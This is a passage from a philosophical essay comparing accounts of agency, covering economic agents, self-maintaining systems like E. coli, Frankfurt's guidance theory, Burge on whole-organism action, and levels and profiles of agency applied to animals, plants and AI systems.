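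Ross and his critics also disagree about whether economics would predict better if its agents were more like people. Ross has continued to think it would not, and he titled a 2022 article *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*. Only the success of different models can settle this disagreement.

The choice of word does harm when someone draws a conclusion about people from a claim about economic agents. Ross's example is the economist Robert Lucas, whose theory implied that all unemployment is voluntary. Critics heard this as a callous remark about people who had lost their jobs. Lucas protested that he was describing a property of markets, and that his claim had nothing to do with how miserable or frustrated any worker was. If he was right, the theory does not show that the unemployed chose their situation and deserve no help.

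Inferences from the parts of a person to the whole person can fail too. One research team concluded from a study of dopamine neurons, which help the brain value rewards, that people do not value a reward by what they give up to get it. Ross objects that this confuses the neurons' valuations with the person's. If we treat a group of dopamine neurons as an agent, it may do best by suppressing the circuits that compete with it, but the person then becomes an addict.

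A program that trades shares can be an excellent economic agent without having wants, welfare or responsibility, so a machine's consistent choices do not establish that it has them. Consistency is not necessary for them either, since a person whose preferences keep changing still has interests and can still be to blame for what she does.

Ross's agents are also too short-lived for some purposes. He accepts that a person can become a new agent whenever her preferences change, and takes this as a reason not to identify economic agents with people. A man who borrows money and then loses all interest in repaying it may have become a new economic agent, but he still owes the money. Similarly, a company that rewrote its chatbot's prompt might have a new economic agent, but it would presumably still owe any refunds the old one had promised.

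## What wider accounts of agency add

The man who loses interest in repaying his loan is still one man, because his body keeps breathing, digesting and repairing itself whatever he wants. Some philosophers think this self-maintenance, rather than consistent choice, makes something an agent. Others look for agency in an individual's control over its own movements, or describe levels and profiles of agency instead of setting a single threshold.

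### Systems that keep themselves going

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings (individuality). It must be the active source of at least some of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry). It must also regulate this interaction according to norms that come from the agent itself, where a norm is any standard the agent can meet or fail to meet.

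Ordinary cases show why they require all three conditions. A gas in a bottle fails the first, individuality, because the bottle sets its boundary. When a cat pulls her kitten close on a cold night, the kitten is an individual and the warmth is good for it, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but the tremors don't serve any of her norms.

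The second condition is difficult to state precisely. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. They also consider statistical measures of which side influences the other more. These would hardly separate a woman who dives off a cliff from one who falls off it, because gravity dominates both descents almost from the start. They settle on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

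$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here S is the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings. Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other, p is a condition in Q that the system can change, and T is the period in which it does so. The first two equations treat both sides alike, but the third applies only to the system. The diver's leg muscles, which are part of S, end the ground's support for her, and gravity then makes her fall. The other woman also loses the ground's support, but not through any action of her muscles. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as a variable, so the answer still depends on the frame.

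### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Their clearest example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards food. *Escherichia coli* can't steer. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, then reverses some of its flagella, the rotating filaments that drive it, and tumbles until it faces a random new direction. But when it detects that the sugar around it has become more concentrated over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often.

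Suppose the bacterium can move only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down. Half its runs take it 30 micrometres up and half take it 20 micrometres down, an average gain of 5 micrometres per run. The average run lasts 1.25 seconds, so it climbs at 4 micrometres a second. In a minute it gets 240 micrometres closer to the sugar, more than 100 times its own length, without registering anything about where the sugar is.

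The bacterium meets the first condition because its chemical reactions produce the membrane and enzymes that keep those reactions going. In the formal version of the definition, an individual is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if isolated. The sugar outside is not part of the network because it doesn't depend on the bacterium. The bacterium meets the second condition by changing how often its flagella reverse, which changes how much sugar it finds. It meets the third because it needs sugar to keep its reactions going. If it swims the wrong way for long enough, it will starve, and this is a failure regardless of what an observer wants.

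### Why self-maintenance might matter

Every behaviour fits some utility function. The bacterium's path, for example, fits a function that rewards it for taking exactly that path. The third condition offers a way out of this problem. Self-maintenance provides a reason to prefer a function that rewards getting sugar, because a bacterium that gets none stops existing.

Barandiaran and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas for an argument about the system boundary. A clock is one thing, and not just a collection of cogs, because people treat it as a clock. If people also needed an observer to make them individuals, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore make themselves into individuals. This seems right, but it doesn't show that every *agent* must do so. Self-made individuals could build a machine and treat it as one thing, and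 the regress would stop with them.

Their conclusion about machines is nearly the reverse of the economic one. They hold that a system that only satisfies norms set from outside, for example by optimising a function someone else fixed, should not serve as a model of agency. This excludes a chess program, and presumably a language-model agent that gets its goal from a prompt. But they don't require agents to be alive, so a robot might qualify if its habits sustained one another and it acted in ways that protected them. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still traces agency from the self-maintenance of the simplest cells to human autonomy.

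Trees fit this account much better than machines do. A tree that closes the pores in its leaves during a drought loses less water, and it does this through processes that keep it alive. It therefore seems to meet all three conditions, although most people would hesitate to call it an agent.

Some biologists object that calling an organism an agent explains nothing, because natural selection already explains why bacteria swim towards sugar. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that agency causes the swimming. But Barandiaran and colleagues are mainly trying to say what an agent is, and a definition can be useful for that even if something else explains how agents arose.

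### Where self-maintenance gives doubtful answers

Under the formal definition, the way an agent changes its interaction with its surroundings must help to maintain some of the processes that make it up. A honeybee's attack on a mammal usually fails this condition, because the bee leaves its sting in the skin and dies. Yet the attack looks like a clear case of action, since the bee picks a target and flies at it. We could say that the colony is the agent and that the sting protects it, but then the bee is an agent when it drinks nectar and only part of one when it attacks, although it flies and aims in much the same way both times.

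Barandiaran and colleagues have another reply, because they allow norms that are not biological. A hunger striker damages his body, but he may be maintaining a social identity or a way of life, and these can also sustain themselves. This reply is plausible for people but hard to apply to a bee.

The definition may also be too broad. Heat from a forest fire dries the nearest trees, which burn and produce more heat, and a large fire creates winds that supply it with air. If a modeller treats the wind as a condition that the fire changes, the fire seems to act on its surroundings in a way that keeps it going. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that an agent compensates for threats, whereas a fire running out of fuel does not. This is a good answer, but compensation alone is not enough either, because a thermostat also compensates when a room gets cold. The definition therefore depends on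 requiring both self-maintenance and compensation.

In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't digest, and that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The connection between the bacterium's sensors and its flagella therefore works whether or not the chemical does the bacterium any good. By contrast, Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They also argue that a part that follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the rest of the system, acts on the system like an outside constraint. By that standard, the swimming of Adler's bacteria may be closer to a knee-jerk reflex, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether reflexes count as actions.

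### Frankfurt's spider

In 1978 Frankfurt proposed another way to separate what an agent does from what merely happens to it. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes it, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and their movements are directed at getting it from one place to another. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the spider would not be walking. Frankfurt thought the same contrast exists between a person who raises her arm and one whose arm simply goes up. If he was right, the difference can't lie in anything that spiders lack, such as the ability to deliberate.

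Frankfurt's own explanation is guidance. A movement is an action if the individual is in charge of it while it is happening and would correct it if it went wrong, even if no correction is ever needed. A driver coasting downhill may leave the wheel and pedals alone because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still in control because he is ready to step in. Guidance also explains why the climber's slip was not an action. His intention caused it, but he was not controlling his hand when it slipped.

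Guidance works like the adaptation test on a much shorter timescale. A spider that meets a pebble can lift its leg higher at once, without first forming a new habit. An observer could therefore test for guidance by putting small obstacles in the way of a movement.

However, many parts of the body also correct themselves. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which helps her see, and narrow when it returns. Frankfurt accepted that this movement has a purpose but denied that the person guides it, because a mechanism inside her does. He therefore needs to explain when a mechanism's control is also the individual's, and calling it guidance doesn't explain that. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, argues that the later theories based on Frankfurt's have so far been problematic. It recommends another of his claims, that actions and mere bodily movements are inherently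 different, and considers Anscombe's approach a better way to take that difference seriously.

A defender of the standard theory could also argue that spiders have intentions, a possibility that the lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raise, citing research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. If this requires a simple plan, a causal theory that doesn't require language might cover the spider. But Frankfurt could then repeat his argument with a simpler animal.

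### Burge and the whole organism

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) extends agency to single cells. He starts from examples such as eating, swimming and mating, which he considers active in any creature that does them. In his view, the whole organism does all of these in a coordinated way, and they come from its "central behavioral capacities" rather than purely from one of its parts.

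A paramecium, a single-celled organism, turns its body so that its mouth faces its food. Burge counts this as part of eating, which the whole cell does. He attributes the widening of its gullet only to a part of the cell, and he doesn't count the transfer of proteins through its membrane as something the whole cell does. In people, he counts turning your head towards a noise as an action, but not the small jumps your eyes make on the way. Shivering and coughing are useful, and we attribute them to the whole person, but they come from peripheral systems, so they are not normally actions. Coughing deliberately to get someone's attention is an action. Plants don't behave at all on his view, so a root that grows towards water is not acting.

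It is hard to say what "central" means in a creature without a nervous system. If it refers to the cell's nucleus, widening the gullet would be an action too, because the nucleus helps to regulate almost everything a cell does, through the genes that are active in it. If it refers to whatever produces the behaviour we already consider active, Burge can classify the cases as he wants but can't explain why they belong where he puts them. He doesn't claim to give a strict definition, so he could accept this for now, but it leaves the boundary problem unsolved.

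A better sign of central control might be that an organism balances several competing needs in one movement. *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean, moves up and down in its lake each day and uses several senses to find the depth that suits it best overall. A cough doesn't balance needs in this way. But a slime mould also balances getting food against avoiding light, and it has no control centre, so an organism can evidently combine information without sending it all to one place.

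Wider accounts of agency make plants harder to exclude. In 2014 Ryo Tabata and colleagues reported that when some roots of thale cress run short of nitrogen, they send a chemical signal to the shoot, which makes roots elsewhere take up more nitrate. The plant coordinates its parts and corrects a shortage. Burge can still exclude it by arguing that this is not behaviour, but he would have to explain why behaviour in his sense matters more than coordination.

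The table shows where his account and the self-maintenance account differ. "Probably" and "doubtful" mark verdicts inferred from the general definitions, for cases the philosophers do not discuss themselves.

| Is it an action? | Barandiaran and colleagues | Burge |
|---|---|---|
| A paramecium turns towards food | Probably | Yes |
| A cell pumps ions through its membrane | Yes, in a minimal form | Probably not |
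| A person coughs by reflex | Left open | No |
| A bee stings and dies | Doubtful | Probably |
| A tree closes its leaf pores in a drought | Probably | No |

### Levels of agency

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) that evolution can't prepare animals for everything they might meet, so some have evolved to pursue goals, decide how best to reach them in the current situation and monitor whether their behaviour is working. He distinguishes four types of agency among the ancestors of modern humans. In his account, early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, early mammals were intentional agents and early apes were rational agents, while shared agency began with the first humans.

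In Tomasello's scheme, beavers would presumably have at least intentional agency, because they are mammals. But an animal's place in the family tree doesn't determine the level of everything it does. The beavers that moved their failed dam seem to have monitored what their work achieved, while the ones that piled mud on a loudspeaker showed less sign of this. The scheme also follows a single line of descent, which leaves out octopuses, trees and machines. To include them, we would have to place them by what they can do, which would require a test for each level.

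Dennett's levels are easier to apply to other systems because they depend on how a system adapts. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe four levels in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI with causal models. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A species that evolves thicker fur over thousands of generations is on the first level, while a person who puts on a coat is on a higher one.

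MacDermott and colleagues suggest that language models probably belong on the highest level, because they learn from human writing and from their prompts. Yet a model with fixed weights normally retains nothing from its previous run, whereas even a mouse remembers past experiences. A system on a high level can therefore lack abilities that animals on lower levels have, so we can't infer those abilities from its level alone.

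Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues use another set of levels in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems might soon matter morally. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also accept or reject these states, and a rational agent can also judge whether they are justified. A smoker who wants a cigarette and goes out to buy one is acting intentionally. If he wishes he didn't want it, he is reflecting on his desire. If he decides that "just one more" is a bad reason because he used it yesterday too, he is judging whether his reason is justified.

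"Rational" means something different in each scheme. Tomasello uses it for a type of agency that began with early apes. Long and colleagues use it for agents that can judge their own reasons, and economists use it for anything that chooses consistently. The program that spends half its budget on each good is rational only in the economists' sense.

### Reflective agency

The idea of reflective agency owes much to Frankfurt's 1971 paper, which held that a person identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. In 1975 Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If a smoker's wish to be free of his craving needs a further wish to support it, the series of wishes has no obvious end. If it doesn't, it is unclear why the first wish represents what he really wants any better than the craving does.

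According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman answers that people have lasting policies about which desires to treat as reasons. These policies have authority because they help make someone the same agent over time. The smoker might have a policy of never treating a craving as a reason to smoke, and this policy connects his decision today with what he did last month and plans to do next year.

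Even if Bratman is right, reflection seems to distinguish a more sophisticated kind of agency, not agency as such. Alfred Mele argues that someone who acts on a desire she rejects still takes part in the action, although in a defective way. A smoker who hates his habit still lights the cigarette himself. A three-month-old baby presumably has no policies about her desires, yet she can learn to move a mobile by kicking.

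### Whether a profile solves the boundary problem

MacDermott and colleagues also split agency into eight dimensions. Their example is Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. His degrees of freedom are the options open to him, and his influence is the difference his choice makes to the grass. Four dimensions concern adaptation: how quickly he adjusts if someone replaces the lawn with grass that needs less water, how well he adjusts, how many kinds of change he can cope with, and how many different goals he could pursue. The last two are coherence, or how far his decisions serve the same goal, and self-preservation.

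Some of these are odd measures of agency. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a language model has more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do, but releasing it to the public doesn't seem to make it more of an agent. A prisoner has few options and little influence, yet we would normally say that he has lost his freedom rather than part of his capacity to act.

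They could reply that they treat agency as relative to the variables in a model. If the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency in a model of only his sprinkler and his grass, but he may have some in a model that includes his walks around the garden. This reply is consistent, but it means some of the scores describe his situation as much as him.

AlphaGo is more coherent than a human but has far fewer options, so ranking the two depends on how we weight each dimension, as with the baby and the delivery robot. The weights also determine which systems count as agents. Suppose that, on two of the capacities that Chai and Railton list, the baby scores 8 for learning and 1 for planning, while the robot scores 0 and 7. If we add the scores and require a total of at least 8, the baby's 9 makes it an agent and the robot's 7 does not. If we instead multiply learning by 0.5 and planning by 1.5 before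 adding, the baby gets 5.5 and the robot 10.5, so only the robot is an agent.

A profile by itself therefore leaves the boundary problem unsolved. If every real system scored either high on all seven of Chai and Railton's capacities or close to zero on all of them, there would be a natural place to draw the line. Chai and Railton suggest that different types of agent might correspond to clusters in the space of profiles. They also argue that the seven capacities belong together because they work together. For example, a system that learns from its mistakes needs expectations that can turn out to be wrong.

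Animals may come closer to this pattern than machines do. MacDermott and colleagues think that evolution probably selected for all the dimensions of agency they describe together, while engineers need not build them all into one machine. A satellite navigation system plans a route to a destination but does nothing to preserve itself. If they are right, a single word for agency was useful while these dimensions usually occurred together, and is less useful now that engineers can separate them.

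### Goals, errors and purposes

Dividing agency into capacities does not explain what makes a goal the system's own. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a goal is a system's own if it comes from the system's need to keep itself going. On the reflective view, a goal is fully a person's own if she endorses it. The two views can conflict. A dieter's craving for sugar arises from the same kind of need as the bacterium's swimming, so it is her own on the first view, but if she wishes she didn't have it, it is not fully her own on the second. Many machines' goals would be hard to count as their own on either view because, as Chai and Railton note, people still specify most of the final goals of AI systems, and the systems work out only the plans and smaller goals along the way.

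How goals change also matters. Some smokers quit after thinking about their health, and a few lose the urge to smoke after a stroke damages part of the brain. An economist could fit the same new utility function to both groups, but only the first changed their goal for a reason. Retraining a model to have different preferences is more like the stroke, unless the model can assess the new preferences and has some say in whether to keep them. An account that considers only a system's current goals can't distinguish these cases.

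Failing by one's own standards is different from failing to do what someone else wants. A thermostat connected to a cooler will chill a cold room, which is bad for the people in it, but the thermostat has no standard of its own by which this is an error. When *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it can't digest, it misses food it needs, so on the self-maintenance account the failure is its own. It may have no way of detecting the mistake, though, while the beavers that took apart a useless pile of branches and used the material elsewhere apparently detected theirs. Tomasello includes this sort of monitoring in his general description of agents, but Barandiaran and colleagues require only that the system can fail by its own norms and act to prevent that failure.

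Which capacities matter depends on why someone is asking. A judge deciding whether a smoker is to blame for a fire will want to know whether he could recognise the danger and act on it. Long and colleagues are interested in agency because it might give an AI system a claim to moral consideration, so they care a great deal whether the system has goals of its own. An engineer asking whether a robot can get past a locked door needs to know how well it plans and adapts, but not whether it endorses its goals or repairs its own parts.
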